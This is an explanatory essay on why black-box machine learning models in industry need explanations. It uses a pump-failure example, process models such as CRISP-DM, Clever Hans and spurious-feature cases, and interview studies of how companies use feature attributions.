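# Why black-box machine learning models need explanations in industrial data science, and what the explanations establish

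## What is a black-box model, and where does explanation enter the pipeline?

A black-box model is a machine learning model whose path from inputs to output people cannot follow, because the model is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Companies use such models to predict machine failures, inspect products and score loan applications, but the people who have to act on the predictions often distrust them. In response, data science teams have added an explanation stage to the pipeline, which is the whole sequence of steps in a project, from defining the problem to running and monitoring the finished model. In this stage, they explain what the model did, usually by scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction.

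### A model that predicts pump failure

Take a chemical plant with two hundred pumps. Sensors on each pump record vibration, bearing temperature, motor current and outlet pressure, and the maintenance log shows when each pump broke down. The plant's managers want a week's warning before a breakdown.

A feature is one input to the model, either a sensor reading or a quantity computed from the readings, such as the average vibration over the past day. The target is what the model has to predict, here whether the pump will fail within seven days. A data scientist collects several years of past cases with logged outcomes and feeds most of them, the training data, to a learning algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

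The data scientist keeps the remaining cases out of training and uses them as test data. A model can reproduce the outcomes in its training data largely by memorising them, so its error rate on the test data is a better guide to how it will do on new cases. If the team is satisfied with the test results, it deploys the model by connecting it to the live sensor readings. A maintenance engineer then receives the model's alarms and decides whether to stop a pump and open it up. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary inspection and some lost production, while a missed failure can destroy the pump.

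*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018), a master's thesis written at the German data science consultancy anacision, starts from nearly the same situation. A manufacturer wants to predict when its machines will need maintenance. A neural network should be more accurate than a simple linear formula, but the development engineers may not accept it because they cannot follow how it derives a prediction. The scenario is imaginary, but Honegger reports that the consultancy's clients increasingly faced this problem, asking for ever more accurate models that they could still understand.

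### Why people cannot follow a model

A model can be opaque for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three: secrecy, users' lack of technical training, and the complexity of the models.

Secrecy is the simplest reason a model is opaque. A vendor might sell the pump model as a sealed service to hide its workings from competitors. The rule inside could be two lines long, and a contract or an audit could reveal it. A model can also be opaque to people who lack training. The plant may own all the code, but a maintenance engineer who has never studied programming or statistics cannot read it without a course or a translator. Disclosure and training are not enough when the model itself is too complex. The data scientist who built it has full access and the right education but still cannot say why it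 raised an alarm for pump 14 this morning.

People write the learning algorithm, but the algorithm extracts the prediction rule from the data. Honegger also makes this distinction, noting that one can understand how an algorithm learns without understanding the model it has learned. Explanation methods mainly address complexity, although those that need only a model's inputs and outputs can also be used on a model whose workings are secret.

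How quickly complexity sets in is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the data scientist begins with a formula:

risk score = 0.5 × vibration + 0.1 × (bearing temperature − 60)

Vibration is measured in millimetres per second and temperature in degrees Celsius, and any score above 4 triggers an alarm. A pump that vibrates at 6 mm/s with its bearing at 75 °C scores 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, which triggers the alarm. The engineer can see that vibration contributed two thirds of the score, and can work out that the same pump at 65 °C would have scored 3.5 and not triggered the alarm. An engineer who thinks the formula gives vibration too much weight can identify the number they disagree with.

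Because the formula adds up separate terms, it gives vibration the same weight in every situation, even though strong vibration may be harmless while a pump starts up and alarming once it runs at a steady load. A decision tree can treat these cases differently. It is a branching series of yes-or-no tests (is vibration above 5 mm/s? has the pump been running for more than ten minutes?), and every branch ends in a number. A single small tree is about as easy to read as the formula.

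A boosted-tree ensemble consists of hundreds of trees. The algorithm grows one tree, measures the remaining errors, grows another tree to reduce them, and repeats. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. With 500 trees, each six tests deep, a single set of readings passes through up to 3,000 tests, and the ensemble has up to 32,000 end points. Anyone could check a single test, but vibration may appear in hundreds of trees, at different thresholds and in combination with different features, so nobody can work out its total contribution in their head.

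Even the individual parts of a neural network are unreadable. Honegger describes a standard type, in which units are arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a non-linear function to it and passes the result on. Training runs a case through the network, compares the prediction with the recorded outcome, then works backwards through the layers, adjusting all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A modest network for the pumps, with 100 features and two inner layers of 64 units each, has 10,689 adjustable numbers, none of which has a meaning on its own that an engineer could confirm or reject.

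Companies accept this opacity because such models are often more accurate. Honegger, drawing on earlier research, attributes this accuracy to the same properties that make the models hard to interpret: tree ensembles and neural networks can combine nonlinear responses to single features with interactions between features.

An interpretable model, by contrast, is simple or structured enough for people to read its rule directly. How simple it has to be depends on the reader. Under a strict standard, a person must be able to grasp the entire model at once, and Honegger suggests a limit of two input variables for a linear formula or four end points for a decision tree. A linear formula over forty sensors would fail this standard. A looser standard requires only that each part make sense by itself, so the features matter as much as the formula. A plain sum of anonymous codes or elaborate mathematical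 constructions is still obscure. Whether a company loses accuracy by choosing an interpretable model is disputed.

### From interpreting results to explaining models

Interpretation has been a separate step in published workflows since at least the 1990s. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, set out nine steps for what researchers then called knowledge discovery in databases. The analyst learns about the field and the customer's goal, selects data, cleans them, reduces them to useful features, decides what kind of method suits the goal, picks an algorithm and runs it. In the eighth step, the analyst interprets the results and can return to any earlier step. In the ninth, the analyst uses the new knowledge.

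In step eight, the analyst interprets a pattern found in the data, perhaps with the help of a plot. This made sense because the project was meant to produce patterns. Fayyad and his co-authors wanted them to be valid, novel, useful and "ultimately understandable", and they considered description more important than prediction for their field. At the pump plant, such a project might have ended with a rule, for instance that pumps running hot after a seal change tend to fail within a month. Engineers would have read the rule, argued about it and perhaps changed the maintenance schedule, without needing a separate explanation. The remark that patterns should be understandable "if not immediately then after some post-processing" does come close to the later idea of a separate explanation.

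*CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) turned a similar sequence into a guide for industry, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. Its consortium tested the process on live projects at Mercedes-Benz and the Dutch insurer OHRA. The process has six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023), an interview study led from Siemens, describes it as still the most widely used method for such projects. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) uses the six phases, plus exploratory and data-management tasks that CRISP-DM leaves out, to classify the tests researchers give to AI systems doing data science.

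Chapman and colleagues already wrote of "opaque models" and gave short instructions for describing them. For a model made of rules, the analyst should list the rules and later check whether they are logical, too numerous or contrary to common sense. For an opaque model, the analyst should record technical information, such as the layout of a neural network, and descriptions of its behaviour "such as accuracy or sensitivity". Sensitivity could mean the share of real failures that the model detects, which would be another test score. It could also mean how strongly the output changes when one input changes, which would be similar to the scores that explanation methods produce today.

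According to the same guide, analysts should judge whether the model is plausible, collect comments from domain experts, and make sure that the model uses only inputs that will be available in future. They should also watch for surprises, such as an input that merely duplicates the output. An engineer can do much of this by reading if the model is a list of rules, but it is much less clear what to examine in a neural network. Chapman and colleagues count understandability among the considerations that narrow the choice of technique, so part of their answer to opacity may have been to pick a readable technique at the start. The guide also lists "explanation of models" among the reports that a project might need at its close.

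OSEMN, a five-step list from 2010, has a similar emphasis. Machine Learning Mastery, a tutorial site, traces it to a blog post by Hilary Mason and Chris Wiggins on the tasks a data scientist should be comfortable with: obtain, scrub, explore, model and interpret (written "iNterpret" to supply the N). Durusau (2011), in *What is a Data Scientist?*, relayed a version with a motto for each step, including Richard Hamming's maxim "The purpose of computing is insight, not numbers" for interpretation. An early notice of the post, R-bloggers' *The Data Science Venn Diagram*, presented the five steps as a way to tell a complete story about discoveries in the data. For the plant, those would be discoveries about pumps, not about how a model arrives at its output.

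CRISP-ML(Q) adapts CRISP-DM to machine learning. According to Decker and colleagues, its evaluation stage explicitly includes explainability, both for the people who build the model and for those who use it. Evaluation also covers the model's performance, weaknesses such as lack of robustness, and the success criteria from the start of the project. Like CRISP-DM, CRISP-ML(Q) has six stages, but it combines business and data understanding into one and adds a separate stage for monitoring and maintenance, which Chapman and colleagues had treated as a task within deployment. The other four stages are data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment.

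Interpreting results is an older step than explaining an opaque model after training, and a team can do either without the other. For example, a team may learn a great deal about pumps from a few plots without ever training a black-box model. Another may get an explanation for every alarm and learn nothing about pumps that its engineers did not already know.

Honegger draws the change as two pipelines, which in simplified form look like this:

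data → model → prediction → decision

data → model → prediction → explanation → decision

In the upper pipeline, the engineer learns that pump 14 will probably fail within a week and has to decide whether to believe it. In the lower one, a separate method takes the readings and the prediction and produces reasons for the prediction. Honegger gives the example of a house-price model, where an explanation might be that a home's above-average size raised its price by 50,000 and its excellent location by another 30,000.

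Reasons of this kind are a post hoc explanation, which is an explanation computed after the model is trained. More specifically, they are a feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to a prediction or to the model as a whole. There are many formulas for computing the scores, and Honegger points out that different methods can generate different explanations for the same prediction.

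The explanation is a second computation, made about the prediction, and it can be wrong even when the prediction is right. The diagram is slightly misleading because it shows the explanation as a step between data and decision, although the prediction does not pass through it. Honegger points out that it is trivial to produce an easily understandable explanation that has no connection to the data and the prediction.

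Honegger's diagram and CRISP-ML(Q) also place explanation at different stages. In Honegger's pipeline, each prediction comes with an explanation for the person who is about to act. In CRISP-ML(Q), explanation is part of the evaluation stage, before deployment, when a team is deciding whether to approve the model. A single method may not serve both purposes, because an engineer responding to an alarm needs to know why the model flagged a particular pump, while the approving team needs to know what the model relies on across thousands of cases, including situations that have not yet occurred at the plant.

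### Explaining every stage

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, argue that explaining predictions is too narrow a task. They find that most earlier surveys concentrate on model predictions and only a few deal with the data. Two years earlier, Decker and colleagues had noticed that most explanation methods centred on the evaluation phase and on data scientists.

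Their alternative is Holistic Explainable AI, or HXAI, which extends explanation to six components: the data, the analysis set-up, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality and the channel through which people receive the explanations. In the pump project, the data component might cover who logged the failures and whether scheduled replacements count as failures. The analysis set-up would include the reason for choosing seven days, and the learning process would include the kinds of model the team tried and dropped. The scores for pump 14's alarm belong to the output component, and the share of false alarms belongs to the quality component.

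The argument for this is that when data engineers hand over a project, they deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The decision-makers who receive it also want to know why one variable outranks another, how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data sources under all operating conditions. Feature attributions leave much of that unanswered, so Paterakis and colleagues compiled a bank of 112 questions and matched the six components to the needs of domain experts, data analysts and data scientists.

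Chapman and colleagues had already asked for much of this, telling analysts to record why they included or excluded data, why they chose their parameter settings and what assumptions they had made. The HXAI proposal would bring such information to a wider audience, since these records used to sit in project files that few maintenance engineers would open. Paterakis and colleagues want an AI agent built on a large language model to call the explanation techniques and put the results into words suited to each user. They acknowledge that language models on their own have limits as explainers, including restricted access to knowledge beyond their training data, and they expect external tools to help. The engineer would still depend on one black-box model to explain another, because the tools would not make the language model itself easier to understand.

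## Why is high test accuracy not enough to trust a model?

The data scientist at the pump plant already checks the model by measuring its error rate on past cases kept out of training. These test cases come from the same pumps, years and maintenance log as the training cases. If the model catches 95 of every 100 failures in them, that is evidence that it will do well on more data of that kind. Next year's data may be different, so the maintenance engineer still has reason to ask how the model detects failures.

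### What a test score assumes

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, states the assumption formally while auditing a popular collection of real and fake news articles. Write f(d) for the model's prediction on a case d, and y for the true answer. A user cares about the error rate in deployment:

R_dep = probability that f(d) ≠ y when d comes from the conditions of use

A test on held-out data estimates something else:

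R_bench = probability that f(d) ≠ y when d comes from the collected dataset

Test accuracy is a good estimate of a model's accuracy in use only if the dataset resembles the conditions of use. Splitting a dataset at random makes the test cases resemble the training cases, but it doesn't make either resemble the cases the model will later be used on, such as data from next year's pumps.

Suppose technicians at the plant clamp a second temperature probe onto any pump that sounds wrong to them, and the log records which pumps have one. Out of 1,000 test cases, 100 end in failure. Ninety of those pumps have a second probe, and so do 10 of the healthy ones. A model that raises an alarm whenever there is a second probe gets 980 cases right, an accuracy of 98%, without using vibration or temperature.

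The presence of the probe is a spurious feature: it predicts the answer in the available data but has no meaningful connection to it, and may stop predicting it when the model is in use. The probe does not affect the pump, and its presence shows only that a technician was worried. If the plant later fits a second probe to every pump, the same model raises an alarm in all 1,000 cases and its accuracy falls to 10%. The original test could not reveal this problem because the technicians' habit shaped the test cases as much as the training cases.

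Verma describes the news collection in similar terms, separating each article's content from its publisher's style. All the real articles came from a single newswire and the fake ones from other outlets, so style is almost enough to identify the label. A training algorithm that minimises errors does not favour content over style, and using a larger model or more articles from the same publishers would not change that.

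*Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a study of models that pick out cancer-causing mutations, distinguishes confounding from overfitting. Held-out test cases are there to catch overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data, but a confounder in the data can raise the training and test scores together. The literature on this problem is hard to search because separate research communities pursue the same goal under different names, as Delzer and Bender (2026) complain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

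### The more accurate classifier was the worse one

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell whether a post came from a discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity, using 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online forum posts. They trained a second version on the same posts after people had deleted many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. To test both versions outside the collection, they gathered 819 web pages on each subject.

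| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have deployed the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages. It had learned from words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were about atheism. When the message headers were deleted, the classifier picked up the names of frequent posters instead.

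The researchers found these words with LIME, an explanation method that approximates a model around one prediction with a short list of weighted features. The drop in accuracy on the web pages is enough to identify the worse classifier, but LIME showed the cause. The cleaned version also lost almost 20 points, so headers and names cannot be the only difference between forum posts and web pages.

In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten meaningless features to the data used to train and compare models. In that data, each feature appeared in 10% of the cases in one class and 20% in the other, but in the final test data it appeared equally often in both classes. They kept training pairs of models until the two were within 0.1 percentage points of each other in accuracy on the comparison data and at least 5 points apart on the final test. The simulation shows that two models can have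 nearly the same accuracy on held-out data and still differ substantially in use. Because the researchers searched for such pairs, it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

A machine learning model shows the Clever Hans effect when it makes correct predictions from spurious features. The effect is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to solve arithmetic problems, scraping out the answers with a hoof. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* reports that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the horse was responding to unintentional cues from its handler, such as changes in posture and expression. The horse could not repeat the performance without someone to give the cues, according to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*.

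The standard example also involves horses. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of photographs. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local textures of an image in one long list of numbers. On horses they scored almost the same, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the photographs that contain horses above those that do not.)

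The researchers then computed heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted almost nothing but a small copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. The tags had been in the dataset since 2007, and nobody seems to have noticed them, probably because few people look through thousands of photographs one by one.

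In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag. When they removed the tag from one of these photographs, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer switched from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show that changing the tag changes the prediction. The researchers also found that the Fisher vector model recognised other groups of photographs by the horse and rider, or by wooden hurdles.

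The network's own flaw was that it had learned to use padding at the borders of an image as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so software had to pad the others, and the padding on photographs of aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this flaw when they inspected heatmaps by eye for all 20 kinds of object, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

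Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, repeated the horse experiment with an anomaly detector, a model that scores how unusual an image is. They trained it to treat horses as the anomaly, and it gave high scores to the tags as well as to bars and fences. Their explanation is that the model cannot detect when a feature that separates the classes well in training would be unwanted in use. Only a person who knows how the photographs were produced and what the model is for can make that judgement.

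### Leaks, mixed sources and flawed designs

In the pump example, the spurious feature came from a habit of the technicians. Spurious features can also have other causes that need different remedies, and a team cannot identify the cause from a suspiciously high score alone.

Data leakage occurs when the training and test data contain information about the answer that the model will not have once deployed. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. Leakage in machine vibration data can be subtler. Many studies of bearing faults use recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), in which the same physical bearing appears under several operating conditions. If a team trains on one condition and tests on another, the model can recognise the individual bearing instead of the fault.

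*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) measured the effect of testing models on the same bearings used to train them. It used AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random faulty case above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. One model scored 100% for every type of fault when the same bearings appeared in training and test. When tested on different bearings, it scored 94.8% for inner-ring faults, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-ring faults.

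Putting all recordings of each bearing on the same side of the split prevents this leakage. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) identifies 729 ways to do this for the faulty bearings. But the dataset contains only one healthy bearing, so dividing its recordings between training and test sets always causes leakage, and avoiding it would require a second healthy bearing.

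Confounding by source arises when the answers correlate with where the data came from. In Verma's news collection, the name of the news agency Reuters appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier given only each article's subject label separated real from fake perfectly. There was also leakage, since 19.37% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training data. Yet removing the agency name, the subject labels and the duplicates lowered the test score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the publishers' general style still distinguished real articles from fake ones.

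Verma then tried the models on LIAR, a separate collection of short fact-checked claims, where AUROC fell to between 54% and 57%. Some of that drop may reflect the change from whole articles to short claims. A more capable language model did better than the simple classifiers on the original test, but its performance fell more when the topics changed.

A medical example shows how an overall score can hide such a problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 detector built from two sets of chest X-rays. One set came from the US National Institutes of Health and predated the pandemic, so it contained no COVID-19 cases. The other was an online collection from many sources, with and without the disease. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every image from the first set correctly,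 but in the online collection it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 images without COVID-19 (40%). With so few images the exact rate is uncertain, but the contrast between the sources is clear. An explanation method traced the problem to text annotations on the images.

In other cases the data are fine and the model's design is at fault. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors that learn only from images of products without defects. One of them, a kernel density estimator, compares a new image with all the training images. When images have very many pixels, the distances between them become nearly equal, and the detector ends up measuring how far a product is from the average one. It achieved an AUROC of 94.7% on wood, but on a piece with small holes it responded mainly to the stripes in the grain. Another detector flagged a badly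 contaminated bottle because of fine details at its rim. The researchers conclude that such flaws persist even with vast amounts of data.

### An inspection system after a change of software

The 2024 preprint by Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, traces the consequences of one of these design flaws in product inspection.

The images come from MVTec AD, a public dataset covering 15 categories of industrial products and materials. For each category there are training images without defects and test images with and without them. This suits factories, where defects are rare and take many forms. The detector shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and computes an anomaly score:

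score(x) = softmin over j of ‖x − u_j‖²

Here x is the new image and the u_j are the defect-free training images. The term ‖x − u_j‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two images over all pixels and colours. Softmin is a smoothed minimum, so the score is roughly the distance from the new image to the most similar defect-free images. The system reports a defect when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

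Two measures describe how well this works. The false negative rate is the share of defective products that the system misses. F1 combines precision, the share of reported defects that are real, with recall, the share of real defects that the system reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision (the share of flagged items that are defective) and recall (the share of defective items that are flagged) are high. A simple detector had an F1 score above 0.9 on each of five categories: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. On average across the five, its F1 score was 0.92 and it missed 4% of defects.

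Kauffmann and colleagues then explained the scores pixel by pixel. Most of each score came from the defect itself, but a noticeable part came from irrelevant background. To find out what the detector was picking up there, they also broke the scores down by frequency. The background's contribution came mostly from high frequencies, which are abrupt changes from one pixel to the next (low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark).

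An example with invented numbers shows how faint grain can matter so much. With three colour values per pixel, an image has 150,528 values, which the detector receives on a scale from −1 to 1. If grain makes each value differ by 0.05 from the nearest training image, it adds 0.05² × 150,528, or about 376, to the score. A scratch that changes 600 values by 0.8 adds 0.8² × 600 = 384. Sound products score about 376 and scratched ones about 760, so a threshold of 500 separates them perfectly. If something reduces the grain's contribution to 50, a scratched product scores 434 and passes as sound.

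The researchers made such a change by replacing the software that shrinks the photographs. The original method kept single pixels and discarded the rest, which leaves harsh grain. The replacement used antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels to give a smoother, better picture. The detector's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Precision, worked out from the averages, stayed a little under 0.9, so missed defects caused nearly all of the drop in F1.

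| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, antialiased resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance with squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Distance with absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Distance with fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The variants' results fit the diagnosis. Squaring gives small differences less weight relative to large ones, so a distance that sums absolute differences is more sensitive to grain, and one that sums fourth powers is less sensitive. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, compares small patches of the image and scores the product by its most unusual patch, so faint grain cannot add up across the whole image. Its performance also declined, but by 0.07 instead of 0.12.

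These results come from a benchmark with a simulated deployment. Part of the loss may also come from a threshold that no longer suited the lower scores, which a factory could reset if someone noticed the problem. Verma found something similar in the news collection, where much of the fall in F1 after a change of topic came from a different share of fake articles and a badly placed threshold. Still, an engineer might make the same kind of change to an inspection system, expecting it to help. The explanation had pointed to the fine grain in the images, and blurring them first reversed most of the loss.

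### Could better tests be enough?

Ordinary tests also revealed each of these failures once someone chose the right data. The newsgroup classifier's failure showed up on web pages, the fault detector's on new bearings, and the X-ray model's in a count by source. Pfungst, too, needed only tests to find out how the horse was answering. One could therefore argue that a company needs better tests rather than explanations, and that a model that passes them deserves trust even if no one can explain it.

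A test on horse photographs without tags would have exposed the Fisher vector model's reliance on them, but nobody knew about the tags, so nobody had a reason to run it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) argues in its supplement that the tags escaped notice for almost a decade, and might have done so for longer without heatmaps. The paper takes this as proof that observing a model's behaviour does not work. That conclusion is too strong, because the test on untagged photographs would have revealed the problem.

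Test data therefore need to come from a different source, not just a later period. When Verma trained on articles from one period and tested on another, the scores barely fell, because the publishers had not changed. Similarly, if the pump model were tested on next month's data from the same plant, the technicians' habit would still affect the data. Pumps from a second plant, where nobody clamps on extra probes, would be a much harder test. The easier test may be fair if the company uses the model only at the first plant and the technicians keep their habit, but then someone has to make sure that they do.

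Breaking the results down by group also helps. At the pump plant, a separate count for pumps without a second probe would show that the model misses all ten of their failures. Such counts require records of where each case came from, and someone has to think of the right groups. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that their explanation of the X-ray model needed no information about where the images came from.

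An easier check is to train a model on information that should be useless, as Verma did with the subject labels. If the model does well, the test is too easy. Researchers can also build tests around known spurious patterns. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 of these patterns for models that answer questions about images. Even the best of the 15 models tested often relied on them.

The test must also run on the same software as the live system, and the team must repeat it after every change, even an apparent improvement. The inspection case suggests how explanations and tests can work together. The breakdown by frequency gave the researchers a reason to worry about fine grain, and the new resizing method then showed how much harm it could do. Without that breakdown, a team might never have thought to test the resizing software.

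Even a well-chosen test needs enough failures to be informative. If the pump model catches all 60 failures in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. A plant that records 12 failures a year would need five years to collect 60.

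## Who in a company asks for explanations, and what for?

People in the same company can disagree about whether a model needs better tests or an explanation, often because they want different things from it. Interviews and fieldwork in companies show four demands. Data scientists want to find faults in the model, while managers and engineers want grounds for accepting it. People who may have to answer for a decision want to know what they are responsible for. Some laws also entitle a customer or an authority to reasons. Companies often try to meet all four demands with the same list of feature scores, which may be good enough for one and useless for another.

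### The business team that refused a pilot

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes two projects at a large US e-commerce company. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, with the company's consent to the research, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

One project was for a subsidiary that collects information about people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells it to lenders and dealers. The subsidiary wanted to know in advance whom the lenders would accept. Its analysts believed that applicants with a credit score above 500 were very likely to get a loan, so a data scientist trained a neural network to predict whether each applicant's score was above 500. When the network predicted a score above 500, it was right 76% of the time.

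The business team disliked this figure. They also could not follow the presentation, which covered the algorithm but not why the model made particular predictions. The data scientist thought this did not matter much. The director of data science could not explain the predictions either, and instead proposed a pilot test under real conditions. The company could then drop the model if it had not helped. The business team did not trust the model enough to agree even to a pilot.

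The director's position is close to the argument for better tests, and a pilot would have used new data. But piloting a bad model could lose customers before anyone had measured the model's errors. According to one of the subsidiary's analysts, dealers who receive too many applicants they cannot finance are likely to cancel their contracts.

However, explaining the predictions would not have revealed one serious weakness. The records gave credit scores only as ranges, and the range from 476 to 525 straddles the threshold. The data scientist had deleted everyone in that range, so the 76% does not cover the applicants closest to 500.

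In the other project, two models predicted which customers of an online marketing service would cancel. Only about 20% of the customers flagged by one model, and 30% of those flagged by the other, did cancel. One analyst had expected 80% or 90%. Yet when the data science team presented the results with a ranked list of the features that most influenced the predictions, the analysts called the results useful within minutes and agreed to a pilot. Performance figures came up once in an hour-long meeting. The top features were things the analysts already paid attention to, such as how much a customer used the service.

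One analyst did ask why a feature that the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager replied that its importance might have fallen because the company was already acting on it. That could be true, but if people treat expected features as confirmation of the model and missing ones as discoveries, no list can count against it. People accepted the models because of the list, although it was not a test of them.

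These two cases show that a team can accept weak models because the explanation sounds right, and can reject a model it might have learned from by trying it. The cases come from one company and involve different teams and tasks, so they do not show how often an explanation leads to a pilot.

### Persuading colleagues and plant operators

In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found the same concern in a wider range of companies. They interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, in industries including banking, healthcare and manufacturing. Nearly all of the interviewees mentioned the need to trust a model, and many often put persuading others before understanding the model themselves.

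One interviewee, who had spent nearly a decade building models at large companies, gradually won over the internal auditors with plots and other material they could pass on to their superiors. In return, the team got more freedom in its choice of models and faced fewer demands for monitoring. This may have been reasonable, but it means explanations had partly replaced other checks. Another interviewee worried about misplaced trust, because once enough colleagues say an AI system works, others build on it and nobody goes back to question its assumptions.

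Hong and colleagues found the 22 participants through acquaintances and referrals, and 17 of them described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers. The study's account of doctors, loan officers and plant engineers is therefore mostly based on what model builders believe about them.

There is little evidence from factory users themselves. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, write that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch a system off the first time it produces a wrong result they cannot explain. These users know their machines well and are reluctant to take advice from a black box. This is an informed judgement based on Tan and Hoffmann's own experience as researchers at the automation company ABB, which sells such systems. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a publicly funded German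 guide for smaller firms, also warns that anyone who sees an AI system make an inexplicable error loses trust in it.

If operators are complaining about false alarms, an explanation may not be what they need most. At the pump plant, a maintenance engineer who receives a clear reason for each of ten false alarms has still opened ten healthy pumps. The reasons help only if they let the engineer recognise a false alarm before stopping the pump, or let the data scientist correct the model.

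### Explanations as a developer's tool

When companies compute explanations, the reader is usually someone who builds models. This is the main finding of *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), which drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations.

The interviewees formed two groups. About 20 were data scientists, mainly in technology and finance, whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells such tools, led these interviews. The other 30 or so came from about 20 organisations and talked about their use of explanations. Around half of those organisations were academic or non-profit, and most belonged to the Partnership on AI, an association that develops good practice for AI. These organisations were probably more interested in explanations than a typical company.

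The data scientists without explanation tools hoped to learn why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. They also wanted to know when live data were drifting away from the training data, especially in features with a large effect on the predictions. In the group that had explanation tools, feature attribution was the most common technique. Loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators sometimes saw the attribution scores, but the people affected by the decisions generally did not.

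One organisation in the second group was developing models that recognise drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers used heatmaps to check which part of the face a prediction depended on. A model for detecting raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are often smiling. The engineers would have accepted the same heatmap from a smile detector. They could check only a small part of the company's 100 million video frames this way. Averaging heatmaps across frames is meaningless because the same pixel shows different things in different frames.

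Another organisation explained credit models for financial institutions. Before a model was launched, risk analysts reviewed its feature scores to check that it used the same features as a person would. Many organisations treated the judgement of domain experts as the standard for a good explanation. But when an explanation doesn't match what an expert expects, the model may be wrong, the explanation may misdescribe it, or the expert may have missed something. An inaccurate explanation can also happen to list the features that the expert expected, so a match doesn't prove that the model uses them.

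The organisation also found that LIME's explanations were often counterintuitive. The organisation used approximations of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. A company that chooses a method because its results look right may hide the faults that its analysts are supposed to find. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees was wary of LIME because its results changed considerably from run to run, which is a better reason for doubt than counterintuitive results. The interviewee found SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, more consistent, but did not claim that this made it good enough.

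Bhatt and colleagues report several reasons why organisations kept explanations away from the public. Some explanations took too long to compute, and some could reveal private data. Others differed from what domain experts would say, partly because the models had picked up spurious correlations. An explanation that exposes a spurious feature is useful to a developer, but a sales team that shows it to a customer could lose the contract.

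### What industrial teams want at each stage

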